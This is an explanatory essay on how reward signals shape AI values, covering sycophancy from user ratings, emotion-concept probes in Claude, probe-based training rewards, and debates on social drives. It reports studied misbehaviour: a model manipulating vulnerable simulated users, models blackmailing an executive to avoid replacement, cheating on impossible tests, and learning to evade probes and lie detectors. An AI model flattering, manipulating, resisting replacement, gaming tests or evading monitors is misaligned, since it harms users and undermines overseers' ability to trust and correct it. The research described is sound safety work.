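Suppose an AI has to give a woman her biopsy results, and the tumor is malignant. If the AI tells her the tumor is harmless, her pulse slows, she smiles and she gives the AI five stars. These measurements correctly show that she is relieved, so the AI gets the highest reward for a false answer that could kill her.

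Flattery also gives people real pleasure, even when they have done nothing to deserve the compliment. Drugs can produce pleasure without any good news or compliment. A more accurate pleasure detector would reward all of these methods more reliably.

People face similar temptations. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients, often out of kindness. Another concern, such as honesty or respect for the patient's right to decide, usually stops a sympathetic person from lying. A reward that measures only how the patient feels leaves those concerns out.

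### ChatGPT's thumbs-up button

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The updated model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to remove the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and early users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tested it by hand thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

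A thumbs-up is a convenient training signal because users can give it right after reading a reply. This timing also makes it a poor test of advice, because users rate the advice before they see how it turns out. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls their business plan brilliant, before the business fails.

Such feedback can teach worse behavior than flattery. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. One model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, so a developer who checked a few dozen ordinary conversations might have found nothing wrong. Because the researchers designed some of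 the simulated users to reward bad advice, the experiment can't show how often this happens with real people.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Most people who rate an AI's answers don't want to be misled, so it may seem odd that their ratings can make a model markedly more dishonest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this happens. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, and they analyze a standard form of training that rewards a model while limiting how far it departs from its original behavior. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward r, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

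new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

The number β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before this optimization, and agreement earns 1 point more than correction under the raters' preferences. With those preferences unchanged, the model agrees 54% of the time when β is 1 and 90% of the time when β is 3.

If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has almost nothing to magnify. Shapira and colleagues also tested a range of models, datasets and biases. Rewards that favored agreement were common, and they changed the model's behavior in every setup.

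A reward that scores honest replies higher on average can still produce a dishonest model. Suppose half of a model's replies are honest and score 1. Of the dishonest replies, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 uses a phrasing that the pleasure detector scores at 10, so the average dishonest reply scores 0.1. With weak optimization (β = 0.1), the share of dishonest replies falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. With stronger optimization (β = 1), it rises to 99%, because most replies now use the rare phrasing. Shapira and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same reversal. A developer could therefore test a detector under light training, see the model become more honest, and get the opposite result from training it harder.

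Capping the detector's score at 2 would reduce the share of dishonest replies at β = 1 from 99% to 28%, but the share would rise to 60% at β = 5.

### Mixed rewards

The pulse experiment suggests that one remedy is to combine rewards based on human reactions with other rewards. The car's combined reward worked because each part corrected the other's main fault. A chatbot could similarly get one reward for how the user feels and another for whether its statements are true.

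OpenAI's update also combined rewards, but the new one seems to have upset the balance. In the maze, the researchers could try several weights and see within a few hundred runs which cars crashed. But bad advice may take years to cause visible harm, and by then the company has usually replaced the model that gave it.

Byrnes thinks there is probably a range of weights for the Sympathy Reward at which sympathy matters but doesn't override everything else, since a very high weight would produce an AI that cared only about pleasure and an extremely low one would have no effect. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range lies. The right weight might also change as the AI becomes more capable. A weight that keeps a chatbot honest could be too high for an AI that has discovered a new way to stimulate pleasure.

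Other researchers would penalize unwanted behavior. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes comparing the emotional tone of the user's message with that of the reply. If their similarity exceeds 0.3, the model's reward falls by a tenth of the excess, so a similarity of 0.8 lowers it by 0.05 points. These numbers are suggestions and do not come from an experiment. The penalty might stop a chatbot from echoing a teenager's despair, but a calm reply can be just as flattering, and someone who shares good news may want a cheerful answer.

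Shapira and colleagues instead penalize agreement itself, just enough to keep the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. This penalty changes the rest of the model's behavior as little as possible. The method requires a way to recognize false beliefs, which is fairly easy in arithmetic but much harder when a user asks whether to leave a marriage. It would also not prevent the biopsy lie if the woman had no opinion about the result beforehand.

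### Choosing the judge

A developer can also have someone other than the person talking to the AI rate the conversation. If independent doctors rated the biopsy conversation, the AI would gain nothing from the patient's false relief, because the doctors could read the lab report and would have no personal reason to prefer good news.

If doctors' ratings were the reward, the AI would learn what impresses doctors, which could include confident language and agreement with their own habits. Experts are harder to fool about their own subject, but flattery can still influence them. They also can't review a billion conversations, so a company would probably train a classifier on their ratings, and the AI could then exploit the classifier's errors.

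Judges that an AI can't influence would be safer. Byrnes points out that people sometimes behave well because they imagine how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that they can't manipulate a cartoon character into admiring them. An AI that cared about an imagined person's opinion would have no one to manipulate either, but it might gradually imagine a more lenient judge. Byrnes is unsure whether people can keep up such standards for long without real friends who might catch them misbehaving, or whether an AI would also need such friends.

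He would still keep real people's approval as one motive and balance it against a love of finding and sharing the truth. An AI that wanted only to seem kind might never press an unwelcome point, because people who keep arguing rarely seem kind.

### Slower judgments

The woman with the biopsy would presumably not give the AI five stars if she rated it a year later. Kaiqu Liang, Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested a quicker version of delayed rating in 2025. They trained chatbots to advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. Chatbots trained on ratings given immediately after the advice learned to make options sound better than they were. Chatbots were considerably more honest and useful when the raters first saw a simulation of what would happen next, such as discovering that a product lacked a feature they needed. Raters don't have to wait for the real outcome, but the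 method only works if the simulation includes the harm.

When feedback is delayed, as with a complaint that arrives the next day, it is hard to tell which action was to blame. The AI may also manipulate people to win their approval, a risk that grows with its abilities. Byrnes warns that an AI that wants immediate approval will flatter people, while one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. If a person gives approval a year later, the AI has more time to change what they believe or keep them from finding out what it did.

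The opposite approach is to reward the AI only for what happens in the next hour or so. Byrnes agrees that this could reduce its incentive to seize control of people's lives, but an AI with such a short horizon would be bad at long-term planning, which is a large part of what Silver and Sutton want from it. It would also have a strong incentive to tell the woman that her tumor was harmless.

Developers may be able to delay the rating without giving the AI more time to influence it. The AI could answer one question from a patient and have no further contact with her, and she or her doctor could rate the answer a year later. This would suit a second opinion on a scan better than a companion that talks to someone every day. Even a single answer can affect a later rating, though, if it persuades the patient not to get the test that would prove it wrong.

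## Finding bodily and emotional concepts inside a trained model

A camera can detect that the woman with the malignant tumor is relieved when she hears it is harmless, but not that the news is false. A language model that has read her lab report has information the camera lacks. It has also learned patterns of activity from human writing that correspond to cancer, relief and deception. If developers could find such patterns, they could base a reward on how the model represents her situation instead of on her face. They might find patterns for pain and hunger in the same way, although the model has never had a body. Byrnes leans toward this approach to labeling feelings.

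### From a pattern to a reward

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in these activations, a particular combination of the numbers that increases when the concept is relevant.

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. If a layer had only two numbers, stories about pain might produce (5, 2) on average, and other stories (1, 2). These averages differ only in the first number, so the pain direction is (1, 0). A new sentence that produces (4, 7) scores 4 in that direction, which is closer to the pain stories' average of 5 than to the other stories' average of 1. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have thousands of numbers.

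A probe is a small program trained to detect a concept from activations, usually using labeled examples. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels. These are separate networks trained to rebuild each list of activations from a few components, called features, chosen from a large collection. Researchers still have to interpret the features, which they try to do by looking at the texts that activate them. This method can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for.

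Researchers then need to check what the probe detects, because a probe trained on stories about pain may be detecting hospitals instead. They can test it on text that describes pain in other settings and without the obvious words. They can also steer the model by adding the direction the probe found to the model's activations while it runs. For example, if the first number in the activations (4, 7) represents pain, adding 2 units of pain changes them to (6, 7). If its behavior changes as expected, the model probably uses that direction and doesn't merely contain it.

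The developer then attaches a reward or penalty to the probe's output, for example a penalty whenever it detects that another person is in pain. This gives what the probe detects a fixed value, good or bad, which the probe alone doesn't provide. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more reward.

Training the model on this penalty changes the same network that the probe reads, whereas rewarding a robot for smiles doesn't alter the camera that detects them. The penalty can therefore shrink either because the model now acts in ways that spare people pain, or because its activations have shifted and it no longer represents pain along the direction the probe was built to read.

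### What text carries about the body

Text describes bodies constantly, but it may leave out things that people rarely put into words. Xu, Peng and colleagues looked for such gaps in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). They took human ratings of about 4,400 words from two existing collections and asked four language models to rate the same words under the same instructions. Some questions covered general qualities, such as whether a word stands for something good or bad. Others asked how much a person experiences the thing through a particular sense or part of the body, such as experiencing a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

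People don't fully agree about such things, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as their standard. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, they found no evidence that the models fell short of this standard. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movements, and GPT-4 accounted for all six of these.

The table gives the gap in standard deviations for some of the ratings. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

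| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Exciting or calming | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

A model's rating is probably close to an average opinion, and an average tends to agree with individuals more closely than individuals agree with each other. The negative numbers therefore don't mean that the models understand good and bad better than people do.

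GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. Xu and colleagues checked whether the newer models had improved most on qualities that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch was among the qualities strongly linked to vision, so a model may learn something from pictures about how objects feel to the touch.

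Images can't be the whole explanation, because the companies changed much else between these models. By the measure in the table, GPT-4 improved most on taste, and human ratings of taste barely correlate with ratings of vision. Gemini also learned from images but did badly on taste. All four models are now several generations old. GPT-4's results suggest that a system without a tongue or a stomach can still learn to rate these sensations much as people do.

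Rating words is also a fairly easy test for language models. For abstract concepts, their answers are closer to people's when they rate a concept's links to the senses and emotions than when they list its properties freely. A model may contain bodily knowledge but use it only when prompted.

Models have also struggled to recognize bodies in motion. Kadambi and colleagues describe a model that identified a slightly rotated picture of dots marking a person's joints as a constellation. Newborn babies, by contrast, look longer at dots that move like a walking hen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor on pictures of joint dots, but a small rotation could still mislead it.

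The models did best at rating how good or bad a word is, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to replace pain. The experiment with the fake anesthetic gel suggested that the unpleasantness of one's own pain may matter for empathy but that its location doesn't. Text seems to preserve the unpleasantness better than the physical detail. But a model that rates the word "burn" correctly might still fail to notice that someone in an unfamiliar situation is about to be burned.

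### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed search for such concepts so far is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The instructions banned the word and its synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations. This left one direction, or emotion vector, for each word.

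Several checks suggested that the vectors respond to the meaning of a situation. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. A smile detector would have made the same mistake here as with the biopsy patient, but the vector reflected the danger and not simply how the user felt.

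The main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and another correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple statistics on emotion words might show a similar pattern. But Byrnes's circuit needs pleasure and arousal for its social rewards, so it's useful that a model learns something like them without a body.

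### What steering changed

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and scored the activities with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, enough to win about 77% of comparisons with an activity that previously had the same score. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, so the activity would win about 15% of such comparisons.

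Steering a model resembles the experiment in which light activated the sweet area of a mouse's brain in one of two chambers. The mouse learned a preference, but steering doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when the steering stops. Teaching the model a preference would require a reward and further training.

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to recognize the test. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the figure to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

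In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass a set of impossible tests. It cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strongly amplified it. In one example, amplifying the vector led the model to cheat although nothing in its text sounded desperate.

These effects depended on more than whether an emotion was pleasant. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common. A moderate amount of "angry" made it more common, but with a large amount the model instead told the whole company about the affair. A designer who reduced all the emotions to a single number for valence would lose these differences.

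Pleasant emotions weren't always beneficial either. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed. Strongly steered toward "loving", it called the paintings a profound gift. Steering differs from training, but this result is a reason not to reward a model simply for representing itself as loving.

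### Whose feeling is it?

A sympathetic AI has to distinguish a person's distress from its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's emotions. A developer could therefore penalize the other person's distress without also penalizing distress in the model's own replies. The separation isn't perfect, because the second set also seems to include how the speaker might react to the other person.

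The model also connects emotions with people who aren't in the conversation. In test passages about two people with different feelings, mentioning one person again reactivated the vector for that person's emotion, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A reward might therefore be able to respond to a description of the tenant in the eviction example, who never sends the AI a message.

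However, the model uses the same directions for real users and fictional characters. An AI rewarded whenever its "happy" vector was active for someone else could earn the reward by writing cheerful stories. The developer would also need to check that the happy person exists.

These emotions also don't appear to last as hunger does. The vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers trained another probe to detect a lasting mood, and it did well on most of its test conversations. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they didn't trust it. The model may look back at earlier parts of the conversation when they are relevant instead of storing a mood. To copy a need that builds up over hours, a designer would probably have to add a separate variable, such as the simulated energy level of a homeostatic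 agent.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns in Claude that influence its behavior roughly as emotions influence people. They leave open whether Claude feels anything. They point out that a language model has no heartbeat, hormones or facial expressions, and that in some theories, bodily states are essential to emotion.

The researchers expect models to have concepts of hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort too, and think their method could extract them. They chose emotions because AI assistants express them much more often. Their closest example of a bodily need came from a long programming session, in which the "desperate" vector became active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Language models have a real limit on tokens, so a token shortage may be a better starting point for an artificial need than simulated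 hunger.

### Trading points for pain

Earlier research looked only at what models chose. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues told nine language models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and get as many points as possible. Picking 3 earned the most points, but according to the prompt it would also cause a moment of pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. Each model played 50 times at each intensity.

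Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ usually picked 3 when the pain was mild and switched once the pain passed a certain level. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each extra point of pain cut the odds of picking 3 by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

When the prompt described the pain in words, the results were less orderly and unlike what we would expect from an animal that disliked pain. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain.

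Keeling and colleagues think the game supports the idea that some models represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate behavior, not that it tests sentience. A model could do this by predicting what a person would choose, and no pain follows if it picks 3. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the game to rewards and penalties that don't use the words "pain" and "pleasure", because a model might be relying on the everyday meanings of those words or just comparing intensities.

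In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), Bianco and Shiller looked inside Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, as it played. The model avoided the pain almost completely at every intensity. A probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first layers. But a program that only counted words also did well, so much of the probe's success may come from the words "pain" and "pleasure" themselves. The researchers also didn't test their probes on new prompts.

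The steering results are stronger evidence. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activations for pain prompts from those for pleasure prompts and added the resulting direction while the model was choosing. This shifted its preference between 2 and 3, with the largest effect in the fifteenth layer. No single component seemed responsible. But the pain prompts attached pain to option 3 and the pleasure prompts attached pleasure to option 2, so the direction might partly represent which number the prompt had singled out. An experiment that sometimes attached pain to option 2 could separate the two explanations.

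### Training on a probe

None of these experiments used an internal concept as a reward. Researchers have done that with concepts that are easier to check than pain, such as factual errors and toxic language.

*Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims. A larger model with web search first labeled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes then scored any retraction or correction, and this score was the main part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using the larger model as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

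Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so that training couldn't change the patterns the probes read. The trained model could raise its reward only by writing something different, because changes in its own activations alone didn't affect the score.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Corrections made while the probes were running accounted for 48 percentage points of that reduction, including the effect of earlier corrections on the rest of the answer. With the probes removed, the trained model still made 10% fewer false claims than the original, and this is the relevant figure for whether a substitute trigger can leave a lasting value behind. The model made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training, so it wasn't simply being more cautious.

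The reward probes picked out good corrections about as well from the trained model's own activations as from the frozen copy's. But the training lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues say the result might change with more optimization.

Wehner and Fritz tested this more directly in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). They used a version of the much smaller Gemma-3-1B that gave toxic replies to 23% of a set of toxic comments. For each training prompt, they generated five replies with the original model and used a probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the procedure, replacing the probe with an ordinary classifier that used only the text.

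The table shows how well probes could still detect toxicity afterward. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random toxic reply above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What chose the replies | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Probes held back | Probes trained afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
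| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Surprisingly, training with probes preserved the signal better than training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model has to keep the relevant patterns to distinguish the preferred replies from the others. The pressure on the probes was also mild because they scored the original model's replies before training began, so the model was never rewarded for finding a new reply that they misclassified. The researchers ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

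In a second experiment, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalizing activations that the probes classified as toxic. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty, and the scores of the probes used in training fell from 0.97 to about 0.95. The model apparently learned to evade these probes to some extent. New probes trained afterward scored 0.96 to 0.97, so the activations still contained information about toxicity.

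Reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure. Wehner and Fritz cite Gupta and Jenner's finding that models learned to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning but had more trouble evading probes that give extra weight to the most revealing tokens. Prasad and colleagues used probes of that kind, which may partly explain why their probes held up. When Cundy and Gleave trained models with lie detectors, the models became either honest or better at evading detection, depending on the training details.

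The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against one's own interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". If a model learns to evade a probe, the developer loses both the reward signal and a way of noticing that something is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn that penalizing a model for expressing negative emotions could teach it to conceal them, and that it might then conceal other things too. In their coding test, the "desperate" representation could already cause cheating without showing in the text. Penalizing desperate-sounding text might make such cases more common.

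Researchers are looking for other internal rewards. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several, including a score that a model gives its own answer at the last token. But a model's confidence in its own answer is a poor measure of how anyone else feels.

### When to stop updating the labels

Wehner and Fritz restored their probes' lost accuracy by training new ones, but they had a separate classifier to supply correct labels. An AI that keeps learning for years will need new labels for situations that nobody foresaw. Byrnes's visceral reaction updating dilemma then becomes serious, because adding labels introduces new mistakes, but the existing ones lose their meaning as the AI's concepts change.

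A hypothetical AI manages pain treatment for 1,000 hospital patients, all in pain. It gets a penalty for each patient its short-term predictor identifies as being in pain. The predictor takes the AI's concepts as input and learns from a classifier that detects pain from faces and voices. At first this works well, and the AI is penalized for every patient.

Then 300 of the patients receive a new implant for muscle spasms. As a side effect, it relaxes the face and flattens the voice, but it doesn't relieve pain. The AI has read the manual and correctly represents these patients as still in pain.

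If the updates continue, the classifier labels the 300 patients as comfortable. These labels gradually train the predictor to stop responding to pain in anyone with an implant. The penalty then covers only the other 700 patients, and the AI can reduce it to zero by giving them implants too. All 1,000 would still be in pain, and the AI might even represent this accurately, but its reward would no longer depend on their pain.

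If the developers had stopped the updates before the implant arrived, the predictor would still respond to the AI's own concept of pain. The penalty would cover all 1,000 patients, and the AI would gain nothing by hiding their symptoms. But the AI also keeps reading medical research, and after two years it thinks of most patients in terms of a dozen precise concepts for different nerve disorders, rather than simply as being in pain. The predictor isn't connected to any of these new concepts. If the AI represents 600 of the patients only in the new way, the penalty covers 400, and the AI has no reason to help the other 600.

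A frozen copy like the one in Goodfire's experiment would partly avoid the second problem, because its concepts and their labels would stay fixed. It could process the AI's notes and detect pain wherever they described it in familiar terms. But its training would have included nothing about an implant invented later, and over time it could interpret less and less of what the AI wrote.

How soon the labels go out of date depends on how fast the concepts change. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The patterns of emotion were similar at both stages, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones. This training also changes how the model responds to difficult situations, so the lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors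 had lost their meaning. The result suggests that labels can remain valid through one substantial round of training, but several years of independent learning would be a much harder test.

Byrnes writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he used to find both options unacceptable, so he kept rejecting every plan that relied on either. He now regards the dilemma as a fact of life that would exist even without AI. He sees a similar dilemma with values. Locking in a rule such as "torture is bad" prevents some moral growth and may make the AI brittle when the world changes, while leaving everything open makes its future behavior impossible to predict.

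He hopes to postpone part of the problem by having the AI advise people about new technologies before anyone uses them. He doesn't expect to postpone all of it, because he thinks an AI's concepts could change a great deal just from thinking hard about philosophy. He would also rely on the AI's foresight to protect what it cares about. The hospital's AI could warn the staff that the implant will fool the classifier, and suggest asking patients directly how much pain they are in. It would have to do this before the wrong labels retrain its predictor, because afterwards it would have no reason to object.

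## Whether the values survive a change of triggers

The hospital's AI would object to the implant only if it already cared about its patients' pain. Developers who gave it substitute triggers would want some reason to expect it to care before they put it in charge of a ward. Byrnes describes an easy kind of argument they could offer and a hard kind.

### An easy argument and a hard one

The easy argument is that the AI is like a human being in every respect, so what we know about people applies to it. We know roughly how people raised in ordinary homes turn out, and we could expect the AI to turn out the same way, even without knowing how compassion develops.

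The hard argument starts from understanding how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Developers who understood this could work out which drives and experiences matter, and choose the ones that lead to values they like. Byrnes says this would take a textbook that nobody has written yet.

An AI without a body differs from people in at least one large respect, so an argument that it would still develop human values has to show that this difference is harmless. A few people grow up without feeling pain, but an AI would lack pain, hunger, taste and touch all at once, and no one has grown up that way.

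Byrnes expects other differences too. Neuroscientists may work out only a fifth of the social circuitry, the part that produces most social behavior. The AI might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human skull. He doesn't know whether more intelligence would change its motives. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person, while William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, was also brilliant but later promoted racist theories.

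The hard argument requires more than a list of drives. A hug is warm, presses on the skin, comes from a particular person and often follows some distress. A kind word at the right moment might replace the hug if the relief builds affection, but not if the pressure on the skin does. Developers would need to know which feature matters for every trigger they replace, and also what the child has to learn and at what age. Byrnes hopes interpretability and tests in simulated worlds would provide further evidence, but doubts they would be enough without the theory.

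### A few general drives

The hard argument would be much shorter if most human values came from a few drives that have little to do with the body. Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, believes roughly this. He and Byrnes have argued about it at length.

Cannell thinks that hunger, thirst and pain are too easy to satisfy to train a whole brain, and that most learning serves curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is the influence an agent's actions have over what happens next, which he measures as the mutual information between those actions and the future state of the world. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among four actions. In an open room, each action leads to a different place, so knowing the action provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about where the agent ends up. If two actions lead to one place and two to another, it provides 1 bit. In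 a locked closet, it provides none. An agent that seeks empowerment will learn to avoid places like the closet, and later to collect money, skills and allies.

Cannell thinks children come to want status in the same way. What parents and friends believe strongly affects what a child can do, so the child learns to influence those beliefs. He even considers the wish to avoid death mostly learned, since newborns have no concept of it. Anything that learns well and hears a lot of speech will learn to recognize speech, so an inborn speech detector can only save time. An AI with a similar learning system and similar experience would absorb its goals from human culture, and most of them would fall within the wide human range.

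Byrnes's main counterexample is revenge. People seek revenge because they crave it, sometimes sacrificing everything else they want, and few of them have worked out that a vengeful reputation deters enemies. Some lessons are also too dangerous to learn by trial and error. An animal that had to learn about cliffs this way might not survive, so evolution must have supplied many specific rewards. Curiosity needs direction too, because a curious AI could spend forever running Rule 110, a tiny program that produces endlessly complicated patterns, and never take an interest in people. Cannell answers that empowerment avoids this problem, presumably because studying the patterns gives the agent no more control over the world.

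Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than it seems. Byrnes expects about thirty innate social reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. But Byrnes also thinks the top two or three might reproduce everything important, with hundreds of others adding only subtle detail. Cannell says that curiosity and empowerment are completely unsafe without other drives. He thinks altruism is partly innate, produced by a circuit that mixes other people's goals into one's own, and he warns that this circuit is probably fragile. If he is right, a developer can ignore taste and most of face detection but still has to build the altruism circuit, which nobody knows how to do.

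That circuit might not need a body. An AI that adopts other people's goals can learn that hungry people want food without being hungry itself. It does need an accurate model of those people and a way to attach its reward to that model, which is the grounding problem again.

Cannell would have the AI increase humanity's empowerment instead of its own. Byrnes objects that people want power partly so that they can use it for friendship, beauty and fun. An AI that valued only their power would prefer that they never use it, and might try to remove their desire to. Cannell replies that the AI would also need a model of what people enjoy in the short term. That model would have to cover most bodily pleasures, since a hot bath, for example, adds almost nothing to anyone's future options. So even a theory in which the body plays a small part in learning needs a separate account of why people enjoy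 such pleasures.

### Values that outlast their rewards

The exact triggers would also matter less if values lasted after the rewards that created them stopped. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport gave the example of a former sailor who still longs for the sea, although he may have first gone there only to earn a living. If most values are like this, a substitute trigger only has to work long enough for a value to form.

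The sailor may have found other rewards at sea, such as friends or quiet, so his case doesn't prove much. Animal experiments are easier to interpret. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets and then made the pellets repulsive by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterward, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Psychologists usually call this a habit. Habit is a poor model of compassion, which requires new actions in new situations.

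Learned fears can last long after the danger has gone. In the early 1950s Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to jump a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. After the researchers turned off the shocks, some dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials. A dog that always jumps never finds out that staying put is now safe, whereas an animal that approaches something for a reward finds out immediately when the reward stops. If each disappointment halves the estimate, as in the stove example, an attraction worth 8 falls to 1 after three visits, but an aversion worth −8 stays at −8 for as long as the animal keeps away.

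Substitute triggers may therefore be better at instilling lasting prohibitions than lasting kindness. An AI that learned to dread deleting people's files might never test whether the penalty still applied, whereas one that learned to enjoy comforting people would soon notice if comforting them was no longer rewarded. The prohibition could still fade, because an agent that deliberately tries new actions will eventually delete a file and find that no penalty follows.

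Byrnes expects a lot of unlearning. Parents can shape how children behave at home, but adults who move to a distant city often adopt whatever habits suit them better. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its "childhood", so as a first approximation he would mostly ignore that period and ask what the AI's reward function favors in the real world. But he adds that people from different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AI could do something irreversible, or edit its own code, before its early desires faded.

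### Values from text

Language models challenge the importance of triggers more directly. They have no innate pain signal or face detector, yet much of their behavior is decent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current models to be pretty well aligned. He would find it a close choice between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a median human would reach after idealized reflection, but would probably pick Claude's. He was still very worried about future models.

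One explanation is that people with bodies wrote the training text. A model may inherit conclusions that those people reached through pain and friendship, without having either itself.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what makes such values carry over to new situations. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

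The researchers then tried training data in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

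In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. A child learns from a burn without any explanation, but these models seem to have learned more from an explanation than from thousands of examples of good conduct.

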